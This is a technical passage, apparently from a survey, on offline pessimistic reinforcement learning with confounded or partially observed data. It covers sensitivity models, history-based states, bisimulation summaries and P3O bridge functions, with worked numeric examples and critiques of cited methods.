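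The assumption does not cover the two-route example, where the hidden state depends on an earlier action. There the operator chose between "go" and "stop" at random, so $\Lambda=1$ is correct. The set then contains only the log's kernel, so the false bound of 1.1 remains.

Kallus and Zhou consider a wider class of hidden variables, which also includes those that stay fixed for each individual, such as socioeconomic status, but excludes those that past actions influence. Their method evaluates a given policy over an infinite horizon. It finds every set of ratios between how often that policy and the operator visit each state that is consistent with the log and the sensitivity model. The resulting interval for the policy's value is sharp, meaning that each value in it belongs to some process consistent with the data and the assumptions.

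This precision rules out a rectangular set, because the weights must be consistent across all the states that lead to the same next state and so cannot vary independently from state to state. Requiring the visit frequencies to be stationary also makes the problem non-convex. An exact reformulation as a linear program grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so Kallus and Zhou use gradient descent or, for very small problems, a general-purpose solver. They tested the method on a small random walk, where the bounds contained the true value of 1.5 once the sensitivity parameter reached its correct value of 3, and on a 3 × 3 grid with hidden wind.

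Their description of the scope seems too broad. The proofs require the visit ratio between the two policies to be the same for every value of the hidden variable. Suppose severity is the hidden variable, and doctors treat 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others. Whatever their severity, patients become stable with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.1 if not. Under a policy that treats half of all patients at random, stable patients would be 0.6 times as common as under the doctors' policy among the severely ill, and 2.8 times as common among the others. A fixed hidden trait that affects treatment will often violate the requirement.

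Any method that lets the environment choose again at each step handles persistent hidden variables poorly. Suppose a patient's hidden type determines which of two steps gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Every patient earns 1 in total, but if the environment can switch the type between steps, the worst-case total is 0. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when confounders persist, and adds that hidden variables in medicine almost always do.

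Bounding importance weights directly does not avoid the problem. If an action has probability 0.5 and $\Lambda=3$, hidden information can change its weight by a factor of up to 2 per step, or about 1,000 over ten steps. An analyst can reduce the uncertainty by assuming that only one decision was confounded. Under that assumption, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), applications to sepsis care and a trial for autistic children could still support comparisons between policies at a sensitivity parameter above 5. When every decision may be confounded, the bounds become uninformative near 1.5.

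### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Bruns-Smith and Zhou turn the rectangular set into an algorithm for large state spaces, working backwards from the last step. It forms the usual target $Y$, the reward plus the best estimated value of the next record, and then replaces the ordinary average of $Y$ by

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E[Y]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[Y\mid Y\text{ in its lowest }\tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\text{ share}\big],$$

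where $\alpha$ is the lower limit on $W$. For the informed operator at $\Lambda=3$, the lowest quarter of outcomes consists of failures and successes in the ratio 10 to 15, with an average of 0.6, and $\alpha$ is two thirds. The result is $\tfrac23\times0.9+\tfrac13\times0.6=0.8$, as before. With many states, one regression estimates the cut-off for the lowest share and another estimates the average. A correction term ensures that a small error in the cut-off has only a second-order effect on the value.

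In simulations with 25 state variables, 5,000 samples and $\Lambda=15$, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated value from 433 to 2.7. The uncorrected method chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time, and the corrected one almost never did. These simulations test how accurately the algorithm computes the worst case, not whether the worst case is close to the truth. A separate analysis of a simple linear system bounds the value lost to robustness by a multiple of $\log\Lambda$. This bound grows linearly with the horizon if the system is stable and exponentially if it is not.

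The method can also help an agent that later collects its own data, because robust upper bounds computed from the log can cap the optimistic values that drive its exploration. In preliminary simulations with confounded logs, this worked substantially better than learning without the log, while using the log without correction worked much worse than learning without it.

For real data, Bruns-Smith and Zhou used the MIMIC-III sepsis records, with 25 treatment combinations and a reward of +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. The policy learned by ordinary fitted Q-iteration had a clearly positive estimated value for most patients. At $\Lambda=2$, the average lower bound for the same policy was slightly below zero, so the policy could do more harm than good under a modest hidden influence. A policy optimised for $\Lambda=2$ kept a positive average lower bound. It left more patients untreated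 and gave more patients high doses of vasopressors. At $\Lambda=3$, most of the bounds were negative.

Even at $\Lambda=2$, the bound for nearly 1,000 starting states under the robust policy was −1 or lower, which is uninformative because death, the worst possible outcome, has value −1. This may be partly because the rectangular set can be loose with 25 actions and each action is fairly rare. The model is also doubtful here, because hidden differences in how ill patients are would persist from one step to the next.

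### Where the radius comes from

*A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) lists overlooked factors among the causes of error in transition probabilities. But the usual radius, which depends on a confidence level and the sample size, accounts only for sampling error. In the two-route log, this radius shrinks as trials accumulate, while the radius needed to cover B stays at 0.9. The informed operator's log is not enough to determine $\Lambda$ either, because an operator who saw nothing could have produced the same log with $\Lambda=1$.

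The width therefore has to come from knowledge of what the record leaves out. The covering condition needs a list of the hidden situations behind each record, or a limit on how much they can differ. A smaller study with fuller records or a physical model of the sensor might supply one of these. For sensitivity models, Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the common practice of choosing the bound by comparing unrecorded variables with measured ones. If smoking shifts treatment decisions by a factor of 1.5, and a clinician doubts that any unrecorded variable has twice the explanatory power, the analyst might use $\Lambda=3$. This choice still depends on a judgement about the unrecorded variable, and the same reasoning would have given a false bound for the informed operator if the strongest recorded variable had been weak.

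An analyst who cannot defend a single value of $\Lambda$ can vary it and report where the recommendation changes. For the informed operator this happens at 7, so an expert would need to judge whether the operator could have known enough to shift the odds sevenfold. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting the estimate despite the confounding if the resulting range is narrow, and collecting data that resolve the confounding if it is wide. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, but recording what the operator saw or randomising some decisions would.

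## Using the observation history as the state

In the two-route example, the log recorded the first action, but the learner's state at $o$ left it out. A learner can avoid this by using everything recorded since the start of the episode as its state. If the operator acted only on recorded information, this removes the aliasing, and the lower bound holds without a wider ambiguity set. However, the learner needs more data, because long histories rarely repeat.

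### Why the full history is Markov

Write $h_t=(o_1,a_1,o_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$ for the observations and actions up to step $t$, with rewards counted among the observations. The past adds nothing to $h_t$ because $h_t$ already contains it. The guarantee also needs the log and the deployment to share one kernel. The kernel over histories is

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a)=\sum_z b(z\mid h_t)\,K(o_{t+1}\mid z,a),$$

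where $b(z\mid h_t)$ is the belief. Bayes' rule computes it from the environment's probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. If the policy sees only the history, its action probabilities are the same for every hidden state and cancel. The belief after a given history is then the same under every policy, and so is the kernel.

If the operator saw something unrecorded, the action probabilities do not cancel out of the probability of each hidden state given the history, so the log stays confounded no matter how long the history is. Using the history as the state also requires the mix of hidden states at the start of an episode to be the same after deployment as in the log.

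In the two-route log, the history separates the 1,000 trials of "go" into about 900 successes after $a$ and 100 failures after $b$. The lower bounds on success are 0.955 after $a$ and 0 after $b$, so the learner chooses $a$ and then "go", which has a true return of 1. Histories also protect the learner in the log where the operator always went left after $a$ and right after $b$. That log passed the Markov tests, but it contains no episode with $b$ followed by "left", so a learner that uses histories gives this sequence the largest possible penalty.

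### Counting and coverage

With 5 possible observations and 20 steps, there are $5^{20}$, or about $9.5\times10^{13}$, observation sequences, not counting the actions. If there are two actions, a window of two observations and the action between them has only 50 possible values.

Suppose the operator chose between the two actions at random and all observations were equally likely. In a log of a million episodes, a history of six observations would occur twice on average, and a history of seven 0.2 times. From the seventh step on, the penalty would be about as large as it can be. The lower bound would still be valid, but it would be nearly useless because it would include almost no reward from the last 14 steps.

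The concentrability coefficient over histories shows the same problem. The probability of a history is a product of observation probabilities, which belong to the environment, and action probabilities, which belong to the policy. The observation probabilities cancel in the ratio between the new policy and the operator:

$$\frac{d^\pi(h_t,a_t)}{d^D(h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_D(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

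The right-hand side is the weight that importance sampling gives to the trajectory. Jiang and Xie point out that most offline methods therefore lose their advantage over importance sampling. In their example with one state and two actions, the coefficient rises from 2 to about a million over 20 steps when the history replaces the state. It stays moderate only if the new policy is close to the operator's. For example, ratios of at most 1.05 per step multiply to at most 2.7 over 20 steps.

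### Pessimistic value iteration over histories

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, worked out what this costs a pessimistic learner. They apply pessimistic value iteration with a Bernstein-style penalty and treat each history as a separate state. Let $|\mathcal H|$ be the number of possible histories, $H$ the number of steps, $N$ the number of logged transitions and $C^*$ the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy over histories. The expected shortfall from the optimal policy is then at most of the order

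$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal H|H^3}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal H|H^2}{N},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With rewards between 0 and 1, 20 steps and perfect coverage ($C^*=1$), bringing the first term down to 1 takes about $8\times10^{17}$ transitions for $9.5\times10^{13}$ histories. If the window with 50 values were Markov, 400,000 transitions would be enough.

Hong and colleagues call the bound tight because a learner can only guess when it encounters a history missing from its log. This is a worst-case claim. In the two-route example, only two histories lead to $o$, and an environment with little randomness produces few histories under any one policy.

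They trace the inefficiency to the loss of trajectory stitching, in which a learner joins the good parts of different episodes at a state they share. Suppose one logged episode starts well, passes through state $m$ and ends badly, while another starts badly, passes through $m$ and ends well. A learner that uses states can combine the good start with the good ending, but one that uses histories treats the two visits to $m$ as different situations and has no data on the good ending after the good start.

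Stitching also caused the error in the two-route example, where the learner combined the reward for $b$ with the successes of "go" that followed $a$. A learner that uses full histories never does this.

### Summaries and their error term

Most of a history is usually irrelevant, so Hong and colleagues merge similar histories into a smaller set of summaries $\mathcal Z$. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric that compares only what happens under the optimal policy:

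$$d^*(h,h')=\big|r^{\pi^*}(h)-r^{\pi^*}(h')\big|+W_1\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid h),P^{\pi^*}(\cdot\mid h')\big),$$

where $W_1$ is the Kantorovich distance. A network learns an approximation $\hat d$ of this metric, and histories within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other share a summary. In the bound, $|\mathcal Z|$ replaces $|\mathcal H|$, and there is a new term:

$$2H\big(\varepsilon+\|\hat d-d^*\|_\infty\big).$$

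The new term does not shrink with more data. If $\varepsilon$ and the largest error of the learned metric add up to 0.01, the term is 0.4 at 20 steps, where the maximum return is 20. At 2,100 steps, the horizon of one of the paper's experiments, it is 42, although the total reward in that task is at most 1. The theorem also still uses the $C^*$ defined over histories, which can be exponential in the horizon. The coefficient defined over summaries is never larger and would be the natural one to use.

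Comparing histories only under the optimal policy has a more basic problem. Suppose "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0 after one history, the rewards are reversed after another, and the episode then ends. The optimal policy earns 1 after both, so the distance between them is zero. If the two histories are equally common, an agent that can't distinguish them earns one half on average, yet the error term is zero. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, for example that merged histories share their best action. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the optimal value. As the section on abstractions showed, merging states with equal optimal values can make the lower bound false for a policy that isn't optimal.

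### Three experiments

The optimal policy is unknown in practice, so Hong and colleagues use the policy being learned instead. They add a training loss that pushes the distance between two encoded histories toward the difference in predicted rewards and next observations. They tested this loss on three tasks.

The first was a 10 × 10 grid with walls and lava, where a move went in a random direction 20% of the time. Going down from the start put the goal in a corner surrounded by lava, and going right put it in a safe corner, so the agent had to remember which way it had gone. Half of the 5,000 logged trajectories came from a random policy and half from one that mostly headed for the dangerous goal. Imitating the best quarter of the log led to the dangerous goal. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard pessimistic method, aimed for the safe goal but often went down first. Hong and colleagues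 suspect that the recurrent network, which compresses the history into a fixed-size memory, had lost the early steps. With the added loss, CQL took the safe path.

The second task was a first-person maze of eight rooms in the video game ViZDoom. The agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a piece of armour and lost 0.0001 per step. The log held 50 million frames. Half of its trajectories came from a random policy and half from a trained policy that succeeded 60% of the time. In the harder version, the agent always started in the room farthest from the goal.

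| Method | Mean reward, random start | Mean reward, farthest room |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Imitation of the best 40% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| CQL | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| CQL with the added loss | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The gain from the added loss at random starts is only half as large as the reported standard deviations (0.14 and 0.17). In the harder version, the gain is 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09. The gain is larger where episodes are longer, which fits the theory.

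The last task was Wordle, the word-guessing game, with a log of human games and a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. Imitation scored −2.83, and ILQL, a pessimistic method for language models, scored −2.21. Adding the bisimulation loss raised ILQL's score only to −2.19. Hong and colleagues found that this loss fell steadily even during ordinary ILQL training, which they think explains the small gain. The measurement supports their explanation, but one task can't show that a low loss causes good performance. None of the three experiments compared a lower bound with the return of the learned policy.

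### Short and long memories

Practical systems keep a window of recent steps or a learned summary, and both can bring aliasing back. How much information a window loses depends on how quickly the hidden state changes. Suppose an agent computes its belief from the last $k$ steps, using a fixed guess about the hidden state at the start of the window. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action. On average, an observation cannot increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's belief from the full-history belief, and each transition multiplies it by at most $\eta$. The expected divergence is therefore at most $\eta^k$ times its value at the start of the window.

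If the hidden state has two values and switches with probability 0.1 per step, $\eta$ is 0.8, and ten more steps of history cut the bound on the divergence to about a tenth. With 5 observations and 2 actions, those ten steps also multiply the number of possible windows by $10^{10}$. If the hidden state never changes, as with a patient's genotype, $\eta$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing at any window length. If a corridor separates $o$ from the choice in the two-route example, a window shorter than the corridor doesn't include the first action, and the original false bound returns. A short window also confounds the log if the operator remembered more than the window holds.

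The Markov tests described earlier can help choose the window length, but they tend to favour short ones when data are scarce. Adding the remaining error to the ambiguity set would require knowing $\eta$, which describes the hidden state and is not in the log.

Later work on robots that learn by imitation shows the same trade-off. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that policies acting on camera images have often performed worse with more history, so many systems leave it out of the input. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when the dataset was halved, which the paper tentatively attributes to overfitting. A single policy trained on a mixture of history lengths matched the best short-history policy.

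*BPP* (2026) casts doubt on the added loss that Hong and colleagues propose. In its experiments, training the encoder toward the ground-truth representation sometimes worsened performance on unfamiliar histories. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is coverage of histories, and it reduces each history to a few key frames so that training and deployment inputs overlap more. For a lower bound, key frames carry the same risk as any other summary, because a discarded frame may hold the information that separates two situations.

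*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) uses another compact memory, a running average of past observations called a memory trace, $m_t=\lambda m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)o_t$. At $\lambda=0.9$, an observation from 20 steps ago still has a weight of about 0.012. The paper proves that in some environments traces need far less data than windows to estimate a policy's value. Its bounds assume that the value changes gradually with the trace, so the method suits problems where old observations with small weights make little difference. The bounds also assume that the data come from the policy being evaluated, which avoids the coverage problem.

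The same difficulty affects language-model agents, which act step by step on a text record of the task so far. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) models the agent's task as a POMDP in which the agent sees only a bounded window of its history. According to *PABU* (2026), an ideal summary of the history would be Markov, but nobody knows the mapping that produces it, so the paper trains a model to approximate it. *NeSyFS* (2026) objects that methods based on summaries or retrieved passages simply assume that what they keep adequately represents the underlying state.

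*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that keeping all the text can also make a language model act differently after two histories that imply the same belief, because the model's behaviour depends on wording and order. It proposes computing the belief in a separate module and giving the model only the result. Treating equivalent histories as separate states does not make a lower bound false, but it leaves less data for each state.

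### Uncertainty about the model as partial observability

Memory can also help when the recorded state is Markov. A limited log leaves the agent uncertain which candidate model is true, so it faces the POMDP described earlier, with the true model as the hidden variable. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) calls this an epistemic POMDP.

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a room with four doors, one of them unlocked, and an image that indicates which one. The image makes the problem fully observed, but a learner trained on few images will misread some new ones. If it reads 70% of them correctly, a fixed policy fails in the other 30% of episodes because it keeps trying the same locked door. A policy that remembers its failed attempts gets out within four tries. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best fixed policy can do far worse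 than the best adaptive one.

In such problems, the pessimistic bound is still valid for the fixed policy, because one true kernel exists and the ambiguity set can contain it, but the policy's return can be lower than that of a policy with memory. Memory cannot raise the guaranteed value if the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, because the worst kernel in the set then defines a single MDP, in which a policy that sees only the current state is optimal. With other sets, memory can raise the guaranteed value. Suppose one of two actions reaches a good state with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. A fixed policy can guarantee a success rate of only one half, while an agent that learns from its own attempts does better in either case.

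On the two-armed bandit described earlier, Ni and colleagues also test an agent that maximises the average return over plausible models, with 100 rounds at deployment. Unlike the penalised agent, it tries the unseen arm briefly and then commits to the better one. Always choosing the logged arm would earn 50 rewards on average. If the agent needed ten trials of the unseen arm and then chose correctly, it would earn about 46 when that arm pays off 10% of the time and about 90 when it pays off 90% of the time.

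NEUBAY, designed for larger problems, trains an agent with memory inside 100 learned models and does not penalise uncertainty. Each simulated episode stays in one model, so the agent can learn which model it is in. The episode stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 benchmark datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

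Ni and colleagues also compared the agent with a version that saw only the current state:

| Benchmark (average score) | Full history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 tasks | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 tasks | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit hand control, 3 tasks | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze navigation, 4 tasks | 43.2 | 1.3 |

The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero. Memory made a large difference only in the mazes, where the best conservative model-based method still scored 64.9 over all six tasks, compared with 28.8 for NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned two settings for each dataset by performance in the true environment, which an offline learner could not do.

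*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for adaptive policies wherever learning continues after deployment, and adds that such policies can still be averse to risk. NEUBAY's objective, however, is an average over models, which is never lower than the worst case over the same models. Because this average can exceed the true return, NEUBAY gives up the lower bound on that return. Its designers suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

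## Provable pessimistic learning from partially observed data

A learner that uses full histories as states keeps a valid lower bound, but it needs data on nearly every history it might meet. In a POMDP, a hidden state generates those histories, so the learner has much less to estimate if there are few hidden states. Several pessimistic methods use this structure, and all of them assume that the observations carry enough information about the hidden state. One of them, the P3O algorithm of Lu and colleagues, can also correct for an operator who chose actions based on the hidden state.

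### Why the observations must be informative

Suppose a lock has two buttons and a display that never changes, and only one sequence of 20 presses earns a reward. Each step has just two hidden states, depending on whether all the presses so far were correct. But an operator who presses at random opens the lock in only about one episode in a million, and all the other episodes show the same failure. No method can find the sequence from far fewer than a million such episodes.

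Researchers usually exclude such problems with a rank condition, which requires the matrix of observation probabilities, with one row for each hidden state, to have linearly independent rows. The distribution of observations in a group then determines the distribution of hidden states. Suppose that severely ill patients have a high blood reading with probability 0.8 and other patients with probability 0.2. If a share $x$ of a group has high readings, the severely ill share is $(x-0.2)/0.6$, although no single reading identifies a patient's condition.

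The condition can hold and still be of little use. For example, if the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the divisor would be 0.1, and dividing by it would multiply sampling errors in $x$ by ten. In the two-route example, the condition fails because G and B always produce the same record $o$.

### Linear POMDPs and an earlier observation

*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Guo, Cai and colleagues, 2022) assumes a version of this rank condition, called undercompleteness, and a linear POMDP, whose transition and observation probabilities are linear in known features. An earlier online algorithm for POMDPs with a linear structure, from *Reinforcement Learning from Partial Observation* (Cai, Yang and Wang, 2022), uses optimism to explore and reaches a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in a number of episodes of order $1/\epsilon^2$.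 The offline version has to be pessimistic instead.

The algorithm learns how the distribution of observations at one step determines the distribution at the next. Ordinary regression is biased here because a single observation is a noisy measurement of the hidden state. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, severity never changes, and each patient has three readings. Among patients with a high second reading, 68% also have a high third reading, compared with 32% of those with a low second reading, so the regression slope is 0.36. The true slope is 1, because any group of patients defined by severity has the same share of high readings at both times.

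Grouping the patients by their first reading removes the bias. Among those with a high first reading, 68% have a high second reading and 68% have a high third. Among those with a low first reading, both shares are 32%. The line through these two points has a slope of 1. The first reading is an instrumental variable, related to the second reading through the hidden state but not to the noise in that reading.

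Guo and colleagues use the previous observation as the instrument at each step. They keep every model for which the two sides of this relation nearly agree on the logged data, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models.

The regression involves quantities that describe what would happen if someone set the actions from outside. Reweighting the log gives these quantities if the operator acted only on recorded information. Guo and colleagues prove that the learned policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best with on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, if the log covers the optimal policy's trajectory well. They describe this as the first such result for offline POMDPs that does not require the log to cover every policy.

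### Two proxies for a hidden state

P3O allows the operator's action to depend on the hidden state, which makes the simple reweighting invalid. It uses two observations as proxies, the current observation $o_h$ and an earlier observation $e_h$ from before the part of the history that the learned policy uses.

In the earlier example, doctors treat 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of the others. With treatment, 60% of the severely ill and 90% of the others survive. Treating everyone would save 75% of patients, and treating no one would save 55%. Each patient now also has a blood reading before admission and another just before the decision. Each reading is high with probability 0.8 for the severely ill and 0.2 for the others. The doctors know the severity but do not use the readings. A learner that compares treated and untreated patients with the same pair of readings, and then averages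 over all patients, estimates 68% survival with treatment and 72% without. It still chooses no treatment because the readings only partly reveal severity.

P3O looks for a function $b$ of the current reading such that, for each earlier reading, the average of $b$ among treated patients equals their survival rate. Among treated patients in the log, the shares are as follows.

| Earlier reading | High current reading | Survived |
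|---|---|---|
| High | 78.4% | 60.8% |
| Low | 61.5% | 69.2% |

These numbers give two equations,

$$0.784\,b_{\text{high}}+0.216\,b_{\text{low}}=0.608,\qquad 0.615\,b_{\text{high}}+0.385\,b_{\text{low}}=0.692,$$

with the solution $b_{\text{high}}=0.5$ and $b_{\text{low}}=1$. Half of all patients have a high current reading, so the average of $b$ over everyone is 0.75, the true survival rate under treatment. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.55.

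The method works because the function has the right average at each level of severity. The average is $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1=0.6$ for the severely ill and $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times1=0.9$ for the others. Severity affects the readings in the same way whether or not the doctors treat the patient, so the function remains correct when the mix of severities changes. Lu and colleagues call this function a value bridge function.

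### The backward equations of P3O

With several steps, each policy $\pi$ has one bridge function $b_h$ per step. Let $\tau_h$ be the part of the history that the policy uses, and set $b_{H+1}=0$. Working backwards from the last step, the functions satisfy

$$\mathbb E\big[b_h(a_h,o_h)\mid a_h,e_h\big]=\mathbb E\Big[\pi_h(a_h\mid o_h,\tau_h)\Big(r_h+\gamma\sum_{a'}b_{h+1}(a',o_{h+1})\Big)\,\Big|\,a_h,e_h\Big].$$

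This resembles the Bellman equation but uses averages over groups of logged cases in place of a known state. Apart from the policy, which the learner chooses, every quantity in it is in the log. The policy's value is the average of $\sum_a b_1(a,o_1)$ over the logged first observations.

Two conditional independences justify the equations. Given the hidden state, the action and $\tau_h$, the earlier observation $e_h$ must be independent of the current observation, the reward and the next observation. Given the hidden state, the current observation must also be independent of the operator's action and of the past. If the policy uses only the current observation, $e_h$ is the previous observation. If it uses the last $k$ steps, $e_h$ is the observation just before them. For a policy with full memory, the only choice left is $o_0$, an observation from before the episode.

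Lu and colleagues estimate the bridge functions by making the average difference between the two sides of the equation small in every group. Squaring the difference for each patient and adding up the squares does not work. Survival is partly random, so the squares stay large even for the correct function. P3O instead uses a second function $g$ to look for errors. If $\ell$ is the average difference in a group, then

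$$\max_g\;\mathbb E\big[\ell\,g(a_h,e_h)-\lambda\,g(a_h,e_h)^2\big]=\frac{\mathbb E[\ell^2]}{4\lambda},$$

and the maximum is at $g=\ell/(2\lambda)$. The differences now enter without squares, so the randomness of individual outcomes averages out. The estimate minimises over $b$ what the search over $g$ maximises, hence the name minimax estimation.

### The pessimistic step and its bound

For each policy, P3O keeps every sequence $(b_1,\dots,b_H)$ whose loss at each step is within $\xi$ of the smallest possible loss, given the next function in the sequence. It computes the policy's value under each kept sequence and takes the lowest as a pessimistic estimate. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimate. The tolerance $\xi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories.

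Lu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the set contains the true bridge functions of every policy in the class. The lowest value in the set is therefore a lower bound on the policy's true value, up to the sampling error of an average over $n$ logged first observations. An ambiguity set that contains the true kernel gives a lower bound for the same reason.

The theorem itself is about the shortfall from the best policy in the class $\Pi$. With functions from a class $\mathcal B$, and leaving out constants and the ranges of the functions, the shortfall is at most of the order

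$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal B|\,|\Pi|\,H)}{n}}\;+\;H\sqrt{C}\;\epsilon_{\mathcal B}^{1/4}.$$

The number $\epsilon_{\mathcal B}$ measures how badly the class $\mathcal B$ can fail to satisfy the backward equations. If it is zero, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. But even a small misfit can make the second term large. At $\epsilon_{\mathcal B}=0.0001$, the fourth root is 0.1, so with 20 steps and $C=46$ the second term is about 14, while the largest possible return is 20.

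As in other pessimistic methods, $C$ measures coverage for the best policy only, whereas many older guarantees need what Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage. The definition of $C$ uses a second bridge function $q_h(a_h,e_h)$, whose average in each hidden state has to equal the weight that would correct for the operator's choices:

$$\mathbb E\big[q_h(a_h,e_h)\mid a_h,z_h,\tau_h\big]=\frac{d_h^{\pi}(z_h,\tau_h)}{d_h^{D}(z_h,\tau_h)\,\pi_D(a_h\mid z_h)},\qquad C=\max_h\mathbb E\big[q_h^2\big].$$

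The algorithm never computes $q_h$, but the proof requires that it exist. In the patient example, $C$ is 46. If the record contained the severity itself, $C$ would be 11. If the earlier reading were right only 55% of the time, $C$ would be about 2,000, even though the doctors would have treated the same patients. The coefficient therefore depends on both how often the operator tried an action and how well the earlier observation reveals the hidden state.

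### Hard cases for P3O

The bridge equations can have a solution that a large log confirms even when the assumptions behind them are false. This happens in the patient example if neither reading depends on severity. The two equations for treated patients then become identical, with a solution of 63%, the logged survival rate. For untreated patients the solution is 83%, but the true rate is 55%. With unlimited data, the pessimistic value for no treatment is also 83%, because all solutions of the equation give the same average. So if no observation before the decision reflects a hidden fact, the confounding from that fact remains uncorrected, and there is no warning.

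The method fails in a different way when the operator acts on the recorded readings. Suppose doctors also treat half of the milder patients whose current reading is high, instead of 10%. Treatment then depends on the current reading as well as on severity, which violates the second independence condition. The equations still have a solution, but it puts survival under treatment at 97%, when the true rate is 75%. With a large log, a lower bound computed from this solution would be above the true rate.

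This case is probably the common one. Lu and colleagues illustrate their method with sepsis, where the observations are readings from a medical device, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the actions are combinations of antibiotics. Doctors normally act on those readings. Counting the current reading as part of the hidden state would restore the independence, but the example would then have four hidden states, which an earlier reading with two values cannot distinguish. A measurement that the doctors did not see when they decided would be a better proxy.

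P3O also does not solve the example of the informed operator, who sees a fresh coin at every step. Earlier observations carry no information about a coin that has not yet landed, so $e_h$ is useless. The sensitivity models described earlier still apply there. P3O needs hidden variables that persist long enough for earlier observations to carry information about them, and the rectangular sensitivity models handle such variables badly.

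In the two-route log, the operator chose actions at random, but $o$ does not distinguish G from B. The backward equations give 0.9 for "go" at $o$ and 1.1 for $b$ followed by "go", which is the same false bound as before. Letting the policy remember its first action does not change these values, because the bridge function at $o$ still depends only on the current action and observation. The learner has to include the first action in the observation itself.

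Policies with memory raise two further problems. For each action, $q_h$ has one unknown per value of the earlier observation, but it must satisfy one equation per combination of hidden state and remembered history. With two hidden states, two observations, two actions and a one-step memory, that makes eight equations in two unknowns. Lu and colleagues give a rank condition for this case, but it seems to guarantee at most one solution, not that one exists.

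The other problem is the term $\log|\Pi|$. With 5 observations, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies that use only the current observation, and the logarithm is only 69. A policy with full memory chooses an action for each of the $9.5\times10^{13}$ observation sequences at the last step alone, so the logarithm is at least $6.6\times10^{13}$ and the bound again grows exponentially with the horizon. The learner therefore has to restrict itself to a small family of policies. If the bridge functions are linear in $d$ features and the policies are softmax functions of linear scores in $d$ features, the bound becomes $\sqrt{CH^3d/n}$.

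Finally, the proof assumes that the operator could have reached every situation that any policy in the class would reach. Lu and colleagues regard this as a regularity condition, because the ratio can be arbitrarily large without affecting the bound. The assumption still fails for a hospital that treats every severely ill patient if the class includes a policy that withholds treatment from them.

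### Learning the model instead of the values

P3O needs new bridge functions for each policy. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Confounded POMDPs* (Hong, Qi and Xu, 2024) instead estimates functions that do not depend on the policy. One set describes how an action affects the current reward and observation, and the other describes how it affects the next observation. Multiplying these functions and the policy's action probabilities together over the steps gives the value of any policy that uses the recorded history.

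The learner fits the functions once, keeps a confidence region for each, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Hong, Qi and Xu prove that, under partial coverage, the shortfall depends polynomially on the horizon and the sample size, and the bound does not grow with the size of the policy class. An earlier policy-gradient method for confounded POMDPs needed data that covered the trajectories of all policies. The new method also gives the whole distribution of the total reward, which would help limit the chance of very bad outcomes.

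There are more equations, because they must hold for every reward and every pair of consecutive observations. Hong, Qi and Xu suggest that the model-free approach may be easier when there are few policies and the observations are complicated. They make the same assumptions about the operator as in P3O, including that the action depends only on the hidden state. They also require the history and an observation from before the episode to carry enough information about that state. This condition fails, as before, in the patient example with uninformative readings.

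### Predictive states

A predictive state representation (PSR) describes a history without hidden states, using the probabilities of a few future observation sequences given the actions in them. In the patient example with persistent severity, the probability that the next reading is high is $0.2+0.6b$, where $b$ is the probability that the patient is severely ill. This one prediction is as informative about the future as the full history.

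The rank of a PSR is the smallest number of such predictions from which all the others can be computed linearly. For a POMDP, it is at most the number of hidden states. For each action and observation, one matrix turns the current predictions into the next ones, up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With rank 2, 5 observations and 2 actions, there are ten $2\times2$ matrices, or 40 numbers, compared with trillions of histories.

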